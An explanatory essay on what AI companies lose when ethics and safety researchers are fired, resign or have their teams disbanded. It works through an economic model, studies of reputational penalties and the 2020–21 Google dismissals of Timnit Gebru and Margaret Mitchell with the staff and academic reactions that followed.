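# What AI companies lose when ethics and safety staff are fired, resign or are disbanded

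## What a company can lose when its critics leave, and what would count as discipline

AI companies employ researchers to study the harm their products might do. Some work on ethics, which mostly means harms already visible, such as biased outputs or the misuse of personal data. Others work on safety, which covers dangerous uses of powerful models and the possibility of systems that people cannot control. Since 2020 Google, Meta, Microsoft, Twitter and OpenAI, among others, have fired such staff, lost them to public resignations or closed their teams. Petitions, refused grants and letters from lawmakers followed some of these departures. It is harder to say whether any of this hurt a company enough to change how it treats the next employee who objects. The answer depends on what the company stood to lose and on what would count as a change.

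*What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, describes a cycle that occurred at Meta, Google and Twitter before OpenAI. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and for a while gives their work priority. Then executives lose enthusiasm, commercial incentives take over and the team's funding shrinks. Some of the staff talk to a reporter or sign an open letter. The company disbands the team in a reorganisation and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. This is one journalist's generalisation from cases that went badly, so it can't show how often safety teams end this way. The sequence is still useful because it places the loss of funding well before the public dispute.

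### Firing, resignation and dissolution

Ethics and safety staff can be fired, resign, or have their team dissolved. When a company fires someone, it chooses the person and the moment, and that person leaves with a grievance and usually a story about what they had objected to. When someone resigns, they choose the moment, but the company has already declined to concede whatever would have kept them. When a company dissolves a team, it lays off the members or moves them to other teams. This singles nobody out, and if the members keep their salaries, there may be no one with a strong reason to complain in public.

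In practice, firings, resignations and disbandings overlap. A company that gives a team too few resources may first see members resign and then dissolve what is left of the team. The company and a departing employee also sometimes disagree about whether the employee was fired.

Companies employ ethics and safety staff partly to find faults in a product before its users do. They also employ them for credibility, since a regulator or a large customer has more reason to believe an assurance about safety when a known researcher with a record of independence stands behind it. A third reason is recruiting. OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory devoted to building artificial general intelligence safely, and a mission like that attracts people whom salary alone might not. What a company loses when these staff leave depends on which of these benefits it relied on. It can hire new expertise, but credibility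 takes longer to replace because the successor has to explain what happened to the predecessor.

Fallout, the costs that reach a company because of an exit, can come from several groups of people:

- Staff who remain can petition, leak documents, work with less conviction or follow their colleague out.
- Academics can refuse the company's grants, decline to review papers for it or drop it as a conference sponsor.
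- Recruits can turn down offers or hold out for more money, and rival companies can hire the people who left.
- Lawmakers and regulators can demand answers, call executives to testify and write laws that protect the next critic.
- Investors can sell their shares or put in money on worse terms.
- Customers can cancel, or take their next contract elsewhere.

When academics, recruits, investors or customers react like this, they impose a reputational penalty, which is a loss that outsiders cause by changing how they deal with a company. It does not include fines and damages. The distinction matters because lawmakers can hurt a company that everybody else is still happy to deal with.

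### When removing a critic pays

Suppose an executive wants an internal critic gone, that is, an employee who objects, inside or outside the company, to how it handles the risks of its products. A crude rule says that the company removes the critic when

B > p × C

where B is the benefit of the removal to the company, p is the chance that the removal turns into a public dispute, and C is what such a dispute would cost through all the routes above. B might consist of a launch that goes ahead on time, or an embarrassing paper that never appears.

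Suppose removing a researcher is worth $4 million to a company. The chance of a public dispute is one in four, and a dispute would cost $12 million. The expected cost is therefore $3 million, which is less than the gain, so the company goes ahead. If a dispute would instead cost $20 million, perhaps because engineers have begun to quit over such removals, the expected cost rises to $5 million and the removal no longer pays.

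Even strong outrage may not protect critics, because the company can remove them in ways that make a dispute less likely. It can offer $500,000 in severance in exchange for a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a former employee to criticise the company. Or it can fold the researcher's team into another one during a larger reorganisation, when nobody is paying attention. Say the severance deal cuts the chance of a dispute to one in twenty. The expected cost is then $1 million plus the $500,000 severance, which makes removal profitable again by a comfortable margin.

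Suppose next that a law voids all such agreements, so the company can no longer remove a critic quietly. It now keeps the critic and bears the $4 million cost, and it will consider that risk the next time it hires. If a new safety researcher brings $1 million worth of expertise and credibility but has a 30% chance of becoming a $4 million problem that the company can't get rid of, the expected cost is $1.2 million and the company does better to leave the post empty. When it could still hide a removal, the expected cost was only $450,000 (30% of $1.5 million), and the hire made sense.

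Discipline is a change in how a company treats internal critics, caused by past or expected fallout. A company that expects serious harm from removing its critics may keep them, hide their removal, or stop hiring people likely to become critics. People who talk about discipline usually do so hopefully and have only the first response in mind, but all three look alike from outside for a long time because none produces a scandal. Staff who have seen a colleague punished may also keep quiet, which leaves the company with no critic to remove and no decision to make.

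The rule leaves out several things. Executives can only guess at p and C, presumably from what happened to other companies, which is one way fallout at Google might have influenced decisions at OpenAI. The manager who wants the critic gone also gets most of the benefit, such as shorter meetings, while the damage falls on recruiters, lobbyists and shareholders, so a company may well fire someone even when it loses more than it gains. Keeping a critic also risks a public dispute, because an employee can still go to a reporter. And B changes with the market. Platformer notes that investors valued OpenAI at $90 billion less than a year after it released ChatGPT. A dispute that costs $20 million is negligible by comparison, so fallout that would have stopped a firing at a slow-moving research laboratory may not stop one at a company racing its competitors.

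### Leaving and speaking up

The rule looks at the matter from the executive's chair. The standard theory of how it looks from the employee's comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, distinguished two responses to a firm, an organisation or a country that has become unsatisfactory. People can leave, which is exit, or they can stay and try to put things right, which is voice. Loyalty tilts them towards staying to fight. (Hirschman's exit is a choice by the person who goes, so among the departures of AI staff it fits resignations and not firings or dissolutions.)

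Exit and voice can work against each other. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, but once they leave, they can no longer press it from inside. Hirschman pointed to the Nigerian railways and public schools, where leaving had no effect on the organisation but voice was "fatally weakened by exit" because the people who left were those who cared most about quality. Similarly, the researchers who resign over safety are probably the ones who argued for it hardest. If the company can replace their labour and doesn't miss their arguments, their resignation slightly benefits it.

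Hirschman also described a case between exit and voice. Most emigrants, according to Hirschman, left and soon stopped caring about the place they came from. The hippies of the 1960s also withdrew from American society, but so spectacularly that their withdrawal was "closer to voice", an attempt to influence the people they were leaving. A public resignation letter is a similar exit. It can work only if the person resigning is free to talk, which partly explains why a company might pay departing staff to stay silent.

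Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, recast the argument as a game between an organisation's leaders and members. Exit involves a loss, and the leaders can prevent it by choosing a policy that the members will accept. Voice, the members' capacity to take part in setting policy, also involves a loss, but it wins them a share of the surplus from avoiding exit. For a company and its safety staff, one can think of that surplus as what the company would lose if they left, minus what it gives up to keep them. If the company would lose very little, there is no surplus to share, and the leaders have no reason to concede anything.

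OpenAI showed in November 2023 how powerful a threat to leave can be, though in this case management's critics lost. The nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back. He returned within five days, because the company would have had little left without those employees. In Platformer's account, most of them preferred a conventional start-up, not least because their equity in it was likely to be worth millions. Six months later the co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned, along with a handful of others who worked on safety. Jobs at OpenAI remained highly sought after. On Gehlbach's logic, that demand weakens internal critics, at least where the applicants can do the work that the company most wants done.

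### Whom outsiders punish, and for what

The best measurements of reputational penalties come from a related subject, companies that break the law. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, collected all 585 enforcement actions that US authorities began against firms for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, a firm lost 38% of its market value as the news came out. The study attributes 24.5% of that loss to the market correcting a price that the false accounts had inflated, 8.8% to expected fines and settlements, and the remaining two thirds to lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would from then on deal with the firm on worse terms. The reputational loss was over 7.5 times the legal penalties, which averaged $23.5 million per firm. For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another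 $3.08, of which $2.71 was due to lost reputation.

Researchers get these startling numbers by taking the fall in a company's value, subtracting every other loss they can price, and attributing the rest to reputation. Any other losses they failed to price are therefore counted as reputational losses too.

The same method gives a different answer for polluters. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms which broke environmental law lost market value, but in amounts similar to the legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed to reputation. According to Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of that study, the sample covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and first reports of an allegation cut share values by 1.69% on average. In the 148 cases with a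 documented fine, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the firm's market value, more than the average share loss of 0.62%. Excluding cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, a share the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reran the original analysis and repeated it on newer cases. Share prices fell less in the newer data, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant. This suggests that the result holds beyond the original period, though the replication is not fully independent because Wehrly worked on both studies.

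The usual explanation is that it matters who was harmed. False accounts cheat people who do business with the firm, and those people can protect themselves by demanding better terms or going elsewhere. Pollution mostly harms neighbours, who had no dealings with the firm and so have no business to withdraw. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) tested this explanation on 40 British enforcement cases, using an event study, which compares a share's return around an event with the return expected from the market's movements. In the 26 cases where the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, shares fell by 2.62% over three days. In the 14 where it had hurt third parties, for instance because a bank neglected its checks against money laundering, shares rose by 0.24%, which was not statistically significant. Across the whole sample,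 reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines.

With only fourteen cases, a modest penalty could go undetected. Armour and colleagues also cite a larger study of corporate lawsuits, by Haslem, Hutton and Smith, that found smaller reputational losses, possibly because it included milder offences. In Armour and colleagues' own data, larger firms suffered smaller reputational losses, which is relevant to Google, Microsoft and Meta.

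If this carries over to AI companies, the accounting cases suggest that a company will suffer serious reputational damage when an exit reveals that it deceived the people it deals with. It might have told investors that safety work had resources it never received, told customers that a model had passed tests it had not, or promised researchers freedom to publish and then withdrawn it over the first awkward paper. Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at firms that relied more on implicit contracts, meaning promises that no court would enforce. A laboratory that recruits on the strength of its mission relies heavily on such promises.

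The pollution cases, by contrast, suggest that when an exit signals a danger to the public at large, customers and investors will mostly carry on as before, and any loss to the company will come through the law. A departing researcher who warns that a model could help someone build a weapon is describing harm to third parties. On this evidence, the warnings with the highest stakes may lead to the smallest market penalties.

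The reaction of staff and recruits is harder to judge. They deal with the company directly, and a firing wrongs a colleague or peer, so by the same reasoning they should react more strongly than customers do. That is an extrapolation, because all these studies measured share prices and none looked at resignations or declined job offers. The studies also concern offences that an authority had investigated or charged. Firing a critic is often legal, and outsiders then have two conflicting accounts and no official finding to decide between them.

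### Three tests, and what can go wrong with them

If a company loses something when a critic leaves, three questions help to decide whether the loss has disciplined it. Did the company reverse what it did, by rehiring the person, restoring the team or releasing former staff from a contract? Did it change its rules on, say, publication, severance or the reporting of concerns? Did it act differently the next time a comparable critic objected?

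The answers don't deserve equal weight. A reversal is hard to fake, but it may help only one person without committing the company to anything. New rules last longer, but the company writes and interprets them, and can ignore them. Rules can even help it hide disputes, since a stricter review of research papers may keep the next dispute from becoming public without making the company any more willing to hear bad news. How the company treats the next critic is the strongest evidence, but also the rarest, because it requires a second critic with a similar complaint and similar standing. If there is no second case, the company may have learned to keep its critics, but it may equally have learned to part with them quietly, or have none left.

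An outcome credited to an exit could instead be explained by another event at the same time, known as a confound. The British study by Armour and colleagues shows how much work it takes to remove confounds, even in favourable conditions. They began with 341 regulatory announcements, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries, and kept fewer than half of those 83. They dropped 28 because word had got out beforehand, 7 because the announcement did not specify the compensation, 3 because the company had changed owners and 5 because other news about the company broke within a day.

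Hardly any exit from an AI company would pass that filter. Within a few weeks in the spring of 2024, OpenAI lost Sutskever and Leike and faced both press reports about the restrictive agreements it had asked departing staff to sign and growing questions about Altman's outside business dealings. The resignations are therefore only one of several possible causes of whatever happened to the company that summer.

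The last difficulty is that researchers can study only the cases that become public. Karpoff and colleagues could likewise study only firms that the authorities had caught, but they could roughly estimate how many they were missing. The number of enforcement actions equalled about 40% of the number of firms that restated their accounts. If every restatement pointed to misconduct, the authorities caught about 40% of offenders, and if half the restatements were innocent, they caught about 80%. AI companies publish no comparable count of researchers who left quietly with a severance payment. The British regulator issued a public notice even when a firm settled, which kept private deals from distorting the sample, whereas non-disparagement agreements distort it by keeping former employees' criticism private.

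The public record is biased in two directions. It includes only removals that led to a dispute, so the average loss in those cases overstates what a company should expect to lose from its next removal. It also omits any critic whom a company kept because it feared a scandal, so it misses some of the discipline that exists. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to say which error is larger.

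## Google, December 2020 to April 2021: two firings and the staff protest

By 2020, Google's staff seemed to have twice stopped the company from doing things they objected to, which gave some reason to think they could do it again. The first time was over Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. News of Google's part in it came out in March 2018, 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). The second time was in April 2019, when Google scrapped an outside council on AI ethics about a week after announcing it. Employees had petitioned against one of its members, the president of a conservative think tank.

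Other protests had achieved less. In November 2018, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over Google's handling of sexual harassment. Google stopped forcing full-time staff to take workplace claims to private arbitration, but two years later it had still not met most of the protesters' demands, according to *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020). Wired reported in 2019 that four of the walkout's seven organisers had resigned, and that two of those four alleged retaliation. Google had dropped projects under pressure from its staff, but that was weak evidence of how it would treat the staff who protested.

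### Why AI staff seemed hard to ignore

Belfield's paper, published ten months before the first firing, is the fullest contemporary account of why AI staff had been winning. It defines bargaining power as being able to make the other side pay for refusing a deal, while avoiding or bearing the cost of refusal oneself. Belfield went through five conditions that labour scholars use to predict when workers will prevail, and judged four of them favourable:

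- Large technology companies run services that need constant upkeep, and they mostly serve consumers, so bad publicity hurts them more than it hurts a firm with a few big clients.
- They depend on highly skilled people who are hard to replace.
- Demand for those people exceeded supply. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.
- AI workers seemed willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had quit a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5% of all technology workers.

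The fifth condition, the structure of bargaining, favoured the employers because few staff belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Belfield also warned that universities were training more AI specialists, which could weaken the workers' position if demand did not keep up. Even a senior manager, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's sister laboratory DeepMind, had said that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet".

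Most of this power belongs to the people who build and run the products, though. Google would soon have a problem if enough search engineers left, but it may release products faster if its ethics researchers leave. An ethics researcher's bargaining power therefore depends largely on whether colleagues would quit on the researcher's behalf. The Maven protest had not shown whether staff would do this, because they were objecting to a use of their own work.

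### The paper and Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team of about a dozen people. Gebru, a computer scientist, was known for a 2018 study with Joy Buolamwini which showed that facial recognition software made far more errors on women with dark skin than on white men. She had also co-founded the group Black in AI.

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and several colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises the draft, which cited 128 other works. The researchers described four risks. Training the models uses a great deal of energy and money. The training data are too large for anyone to check for abusive or biased language.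 The work draws effort away from systems that might achieve real understanding. Because the output reads fluently, people can use it to mislead others.

Google had money at stake. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, noted that the company used its own language model, BERT, in its search engine and had an incentive to encourage other firms to run BERT on its cloud service. But Kahn also noted that others had already published many of the disputed paper's criticisms. OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3, then its only commercial product, discussed the model's bias and energy use. The content of the disputed paper is therefore only part of an explanation for the ouster.

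*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the fullest account of what happened next. In late November, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, called Gebru into a video meeting at short notice. She told Gebru to retract the paper, or remove her name and her team members' names from it, by the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's faults, which he was to read aloud to Gebru but not hand over. By Gebru's account, the anonymous reviewers complained that the paper was too bleak and treated some topics "casually". She sent back six pages of questions and replies. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that the paper would be retracted or the Google employees' names removed.

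On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to settle her team. The second went to a mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. Platformer printed it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because "it doesn't make a difference", and suggested thinking about outside pressure, for instance from Congress.

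Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions, and added, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She also said parts of the second email were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her, but Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Gebru had offered to leave later, on certain conditions, and Google ended her employment immediately. Although she had raised the possibility of leaving herself, this is closer to a firing because Google chose when she left.

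Dean and Gebru disagree more about the paper. Dean wrote that the researchers had given Google one day for review instead of the required two weeks, and that they had ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before starting it, and that for two months they had only asked her for updates. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean conceded in his email that someone at Google had approved the paper before it went to the conference, so the dispute is over whether managers could withdraw that approval afterwards, and on whose advice.

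Removing a critic hurt Google, and if the aim was to keep the paper out of sight, the company failed. AI researchers passed the draft around within days. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* records that the paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2021 conference, with Gebru and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" listed as co-authors.

### The petition

The group that ran the 2018 walkout's social media accounts published an open letter. Signatories called Gebru's removal "unprecedented research censorship." They asked for a meeting where the managers involved would explain to the Ethical AI team how they had rejected the paper, a public explanation, and a firm commitment to academic freedom at Google Research.

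Reporters noted the number of signatures as it rose. WGBH, a public radio station, gives the count from the first evening, and *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) gives the count from the next morning. *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing* (Dastin and Dave, 2020) gives one from mid-December. The highest count is in *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline!*, a student pledge not to work for Google that No Tech For Tyrants started after Mitchell's firing.

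| Date | Google staff | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2020, evening | over 200 | about 200 | WGBH |
| 4 December, mid-morning | nearly 600 | over 800 | Kahn |
| 4 December, later | over 1,400 | 1,900 | MIT Technology Review |
| 9 December | over 2,200 | about 3,100 | Kahn |
| 16 December | over 2,600 | not reported | Dastin and Dave |
| After February 2021 | 2,695 | 4,302 | No Tech For Tyrants |

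About four fifths of the Google signers signed within a week. Hardly any signed after mid-December, and even Mitchell's firing in February must have added fewer than a hundred.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 135,301 employees at the end of 2020, so the signers made up 2.0% of its staff. The share of the research division that signed would be more informative, but there is no exact headcount for the division. Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings* says only that Dean oversaw "thousands of researchers", and the letter was open to staff across the company.

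People's reasons for signing are also unclear. On the day Gebru left, the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, accused Google of illegally firing two employees who had been organising colleagues and of spying on staff. Some people probably signed because of that, others because of how Google treated Black women, and others because they wrote papers and wondered whether someone might block their next one.

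The protest over Maven succeeded and this one largely failed, but the number of signatures does not explain why. The Maven letter had 3,000 signatures from Google staff, only slightly more than the letter for Gebru, at a time when the company was smaller. The demands were different. Google could satisfy the Maven protesters by giving up one contract, whereas satisfying Gebru's supporters required senior managers to explain themselves in public and probably to admit that they had treated a colleague badly.

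### What the team demanded and what it got

On 16 December Alex Hanna, a researcher on the Ethical AI team, sent the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a longer list on the team's behalf. Eidelson and Bergen and Dastin and Dave both saw copies. The team wanted Google to:

- take Kacholia out of the team's chain of management;
- offer Gebru her job back at a higher level;
- have Kacholia and Dean apologise to her;
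- explain the dismissal, and open up the way it reviewed staff papers;
- commit itself publicly to academic integrity;
- investigate how it handled complaints about working conditions;
- train managers in racial literacy.

The team said that its research must be able to challenge the company's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas". On Gebru's return, the researchers wrote that her removal had demoralised the whole team (WCLK, 2020). The same day, nine members of Congress, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Pichai to ask about the firing and Google's rules for publishing research.

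Google did not meet the demand to reinstate Gebru, which would have been the hardest for management to accept and was the easiest for outsiders to check. In February it moved the team under Marian Croak, a senior engineer and one of its most prominent Black executives. Croak told staff that Google wanted a manager who could give the subject full attention. The move presumably meant that the team no longer reported to Kacholia, as it had asked, but it also separated the team from Bengio, who had defended both its leaders. Pichai had promised on 9 December to look into the case, and on 19 February he passed on an acknowledgement from the head of research that Google should have handled it "with more sensitivity". This fell some way short of the apology the team wanted. Google also announced changes to its rules on research and diversity.

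### Mitchell's firing

Google fired Margaret Mitchell on the same day, 19 February 2021. She had openly criticized the company since December and wrote that racism and sexism lay behind Gebru's firing. In January, after Pichai met leaders of historically Black colleges, she suggested in a tweet that the company was looking for "more Black people to like you" instead of repairing the damage it had done (quoted in Axios, *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021).

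Mitchell had run a script on her work email to collect notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google said this had set off a security system, and it suspended her account in January. When it fired her a month later, it said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. According to *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021), Mitchell belonged to the newly formed Alphabet Workers Union, which had said when Google suspended her account that it was concerned the company was retaliating against her.

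Both accounts may be true. Someone can break a data rule while gathering evidence of discrimination, and a company may enforce that rule more eagerly against a critic. It would help to know how Google treated other employees who moved files the same way.

Mitchell's firing is also a rare direct test of whether protest over one firing deters a company from another, because she and Gebru were closely comparable. She led the same team and objected to the same managers, and Google fired her eleven weeks after Gebru left, while reporters were still writing about the first case. The alleged security breach weakens the comparison, because Google never accused Gebru of anything similar. Still, the petition, the team's letter and the questions from Congress did not stop Google from firing Mitchell.

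### Who left in protest

Three people are known to have resigned in circumstances connected with the firings, and only two of them gave the firings as their reason.

David Baker, an engineering director who worked on user safety, left on 19 January after 16 years. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Two Google engineers resign over firing of AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru*, he wrote that Gebru's departure had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler".

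Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer who had been at Google for six months, left soon afterwards. According to TP Insights' *As Google Attempts to Make Amends with HBCUs, Engineers Quit*, Kannan said that the company's mistreatment of Gebru and April Curley, another employee Google had fired, had crossed "a personal red line I wrote down when I started the job".

The most serious resignation was Samy Bengio's, on 6 April. He had been at Google for about 14 years, was among the first to work on Google Brain, and managed hundreds of researchers, according to The National's *In blow to Google, AI research manager leaves after two colleagues ousted*. In December he had written on Facebook that he was stunned that Google had removed someone he managed without consulting him. In his much milder farewell email, he wrote that he was leaving for "other exciting opportunities" and did not mention Gebru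 or Mitchell. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the firings had influenced his decision.

Bengio's departure probably counts as fallout from the dispute, even if he left only because Google had reduced his responsibilities in February, when it gave the ethics team to Croak. That reorganisation was itself a response to the dispute. NDTV's *Margaret Mitchell* page carries a Reuters report from 4 May that Apple had hired him. His case supports Belfield's point about scarce talent, although being in demand helped him find another job but did not give him the power to keep Gebru.

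### What the signatures could threaten

Signing the letter carried little risk for any one employee, because 2,000 others had signed it too. It may have annoyed a manager, and those who remembered the walkout organisers perhaps thought harder about signing. Quitting meant losing a salary, unvested shares and, for some people, a visa. Google's executives knew this, so what mattered to them was how many of the signers would go on to make a sacrifice of that kind.

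If one signer in a hundred had left, 27 people in all, and each had cost $500,000 to replace, the top of the pay range that Belfield quotes, the total would have been $13.5 million. Alphabet's revenue in the last quarter of 2020 was $56.9 billion, or roughly $26 million an hour, so this is about half an hour's revenue. Replacing all 2,695 at the same rate would have cost $1.35 billion, a little over two days' revenue. These figures are too low for someone like Bengio, whom Google could not replace by hiring one more person, and for any project that lost most of its staff at once. They may help explain why Pichai could regret the affair in public without reversing it. The OpenAI employees who brought back Sam Altman in 2023 were in a very different position, since nearly all of them threatened to leave and another employer could have hired them together.

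Within days, Bruce Hahne, a former Google employee who ran a newsletter for Alphabet workers, wrote in *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru* (alphabetworkers, 2020) that the petition's demands, like those of the 2018 walkout, all amounted to asking Google to do better. The protesters had not asked anyone else to act. Hahne wanted "threats with real teeth" instead, such as a lawsuit by pension funds that held Alphabet shares, or written warnings from historically Black colleges to students looking for jobs. He also noted that no staff group inside Google had publicly supported Gebru. Belfield had identified four conditions that favoured AI workers and one, weak organisation, that worked against them. In December 2020, weak organisation seems to have mattered more than the other four.

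The threat to staff may have been stronger than the threat to Google. Bender, who had tenure and could speak freely, told MIT Technology Review that she feared "a chilling effect" on AI ethics research, with others keeping quiet after seeing what had happened to a colleague. She would not name her co-authors at Google when the magazine asked about them, for fear of repercussions.

Hahne nevertheless counted the press coverage as a success. He thought it would make Google think twice before it next pushed out a person of colour, "or at least be more devious about it". Google fired Mitchell after a month's investigation and gave a list of violations. It may have done so because it had learned to be careful, or because she had broken its security rules.

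## The academic response to Google in 2021: sponsorship, grants and reviewing

Hahne had complained that the protesters inside Google asked nobody outside the company to act. University researchers were the obvious people to ask, because Google couldn't fire them and relied on them to review its papers for free, run the conferences where it presented its work, and teach the students it hoped to hire. VentureBeat cites an analysis that ranked Google as the world's largest contributor to AI research conferences, and a report that Google hired more tenured or tenure-track professors from American universities between 2004 and 2018 than any other company.

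Academics depended on the industry too. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Abdalla and Abdalla, compared technology companies' funding of AI ethics research with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. According to VentureBeat's summary, the paper found that nearly 60% of researchers at four prominent universities had taken money from large technology companies. Many of the academics who could refuse to cooperate with Google therefore had industry funding to lose.

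### Refusing to review

In the week after Gebru left Google, some leading AI researchers announced they would not review the company's papers until it changed its stance on her. Conferences rely on expert volunteers to choose which papers to accept, so a large enough boycott could have slowed Google's publishing.

A boycott like this is hard to carry out, though. Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, who can then avoid Google's papers only by guessing who wrote them or by refusing to review for the conference at all. Refusing leaves more work for the other reviewers. The number of people who took part is unknown. If they reduced Google's output, the effect didn't last. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2024* counts over 120 papers by Google researchers at that year's NeurIPS, the largest AI conference.

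According to Inside Higher Ed, on 8 March 2021 Google Walkout, the staff group behind the petition supporting Gebru, asked conferences to refuse to review any paper that company lawyers had edited, and to make organisations submit their rules for approving publications along with their papers. Reuters had just reported that a co-author of another Google paper complained of "deeply insidious" edits by the legal department. The group also asked universities to stop taking Google's money until it accepted standards of research integrity that outsiders could enforce, and asked conferences to reject sponsors that retaliated against researchers. One conference had already dropped Google as a sponsor.

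### FAccT suspends its sponsor

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is the leading academic meeting on the harms of algorithms. Gebru helped found it and sat on its first executive committee. In 2021 she was one of its programme committee chairs and Mitchell was a programme co-chair. It also accepted the paper Google had wanted withdrawn. Google had sponsored the conference every year since it began in 2018.

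Collective Action in Tech, which keeps a database of protests by technology workers, dates the decision to drop Google to 26 February 2021, a week after the company fired Mitchell. A member of the programme committee tweeted the news that day, and Michael Ekstrand, a computer scientist at Boise State University and co-chair of sponsorship, confirmed it a few days later. The executive committee had decided that Google's sponsorship would not be in the community's best interests and would "impede the Strategic Plan", which sets out the conference's goals. This explanation did not mention the firings, but the committee had faced days of questions about them. Ekstrand said that Gebru took no part in the decision, according to *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN Business story republished by the Oregon television station KTVZ.

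The committee kept the penalty narrow. Google's researchers could still attend and present their work, and Ekstrand would not say whether the company got its money back. He told Times Higher Education that the decision was a pause, and that Google would be "on equal footing" with any other applicant the following year. DeepMind, also owned by Alphabet, remained a sponsor. So did Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022), a critique that FAccT published.

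Some academics had already withdrawn from the 2018 Amsterdam Privacy Conference over its sponsorship by Palantir, a data analysis company that ran a database for the US immigration authorities. They objected to what Palantir sold, whereas FAccT was responding to how Google had treated its own researchers. FAccT's decision is therefore a reputational penalty for an exit in the strict sense.

FAccT was also one of the organisations most likely to penalise Google, since few conferences had closer ties to Gebru and Mitchell or more members who did the same kind of work. Google probably cared more about NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where it could recruit engineers, and neither followed FAccT that spring. ICML's president told CNN Business that the 2021 conference was open to sponsorship by Google, though the organisers were discussing their future policy.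 NeurIPS had not yet invited sponsors, and its director said the organisers would judge applications by forthcoming guidelines.

### Declined invitations and grants

In March two academics tweeted that they would not attend Google's invitation-only online robotics event. One was Hadas Kress-Gazit, a robotics professor at Cornell, who was invited in January and became less willing to go as the date approached. She called the treatment of Gebru and Mitchell "a real fiasco" and noted that nobody had yet apologised to them.

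Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Ontario who studies the social and ethical effects of AI, gave up more when he turned down $60,000 from Google. In late November 2020, shortly before Gebru left, he had applied for a Google Research Scholar award, which gives early-career professors up to $60,000 with no conditions. On 10 March 2021 Google offered him the full amount to study how companies were introducing AI that detects emotions. He declined "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell" and their colleagues, and told Google he would consider working with it once its leaders had addressed the harm they had caused.

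This is unusually clear evidence that a company lost something by firing ethics staff. Stark had no general objection to Google's money. He had applied for it because he thought Google was building a strong team in ethical AI, possibly the best in the industry, and he turned it down because Google then fired the team's two leaders.

A Google spokesperson said the company had made over 6,500 academic and research grants in 15 years, and that Stark was the first person to turn one down. That is about 430 grants a year, so refusals were probably very rare even in 2021. But Google can count only people who reject an offer. Vijay Chidambaram, who studies storage systems at the University of Texas at Austin and had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he could no longer accept its funding in good conscience. If a researcher makes that decision quietly and stops applying, Google can't tell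 them from a professor who was too busy to apply.

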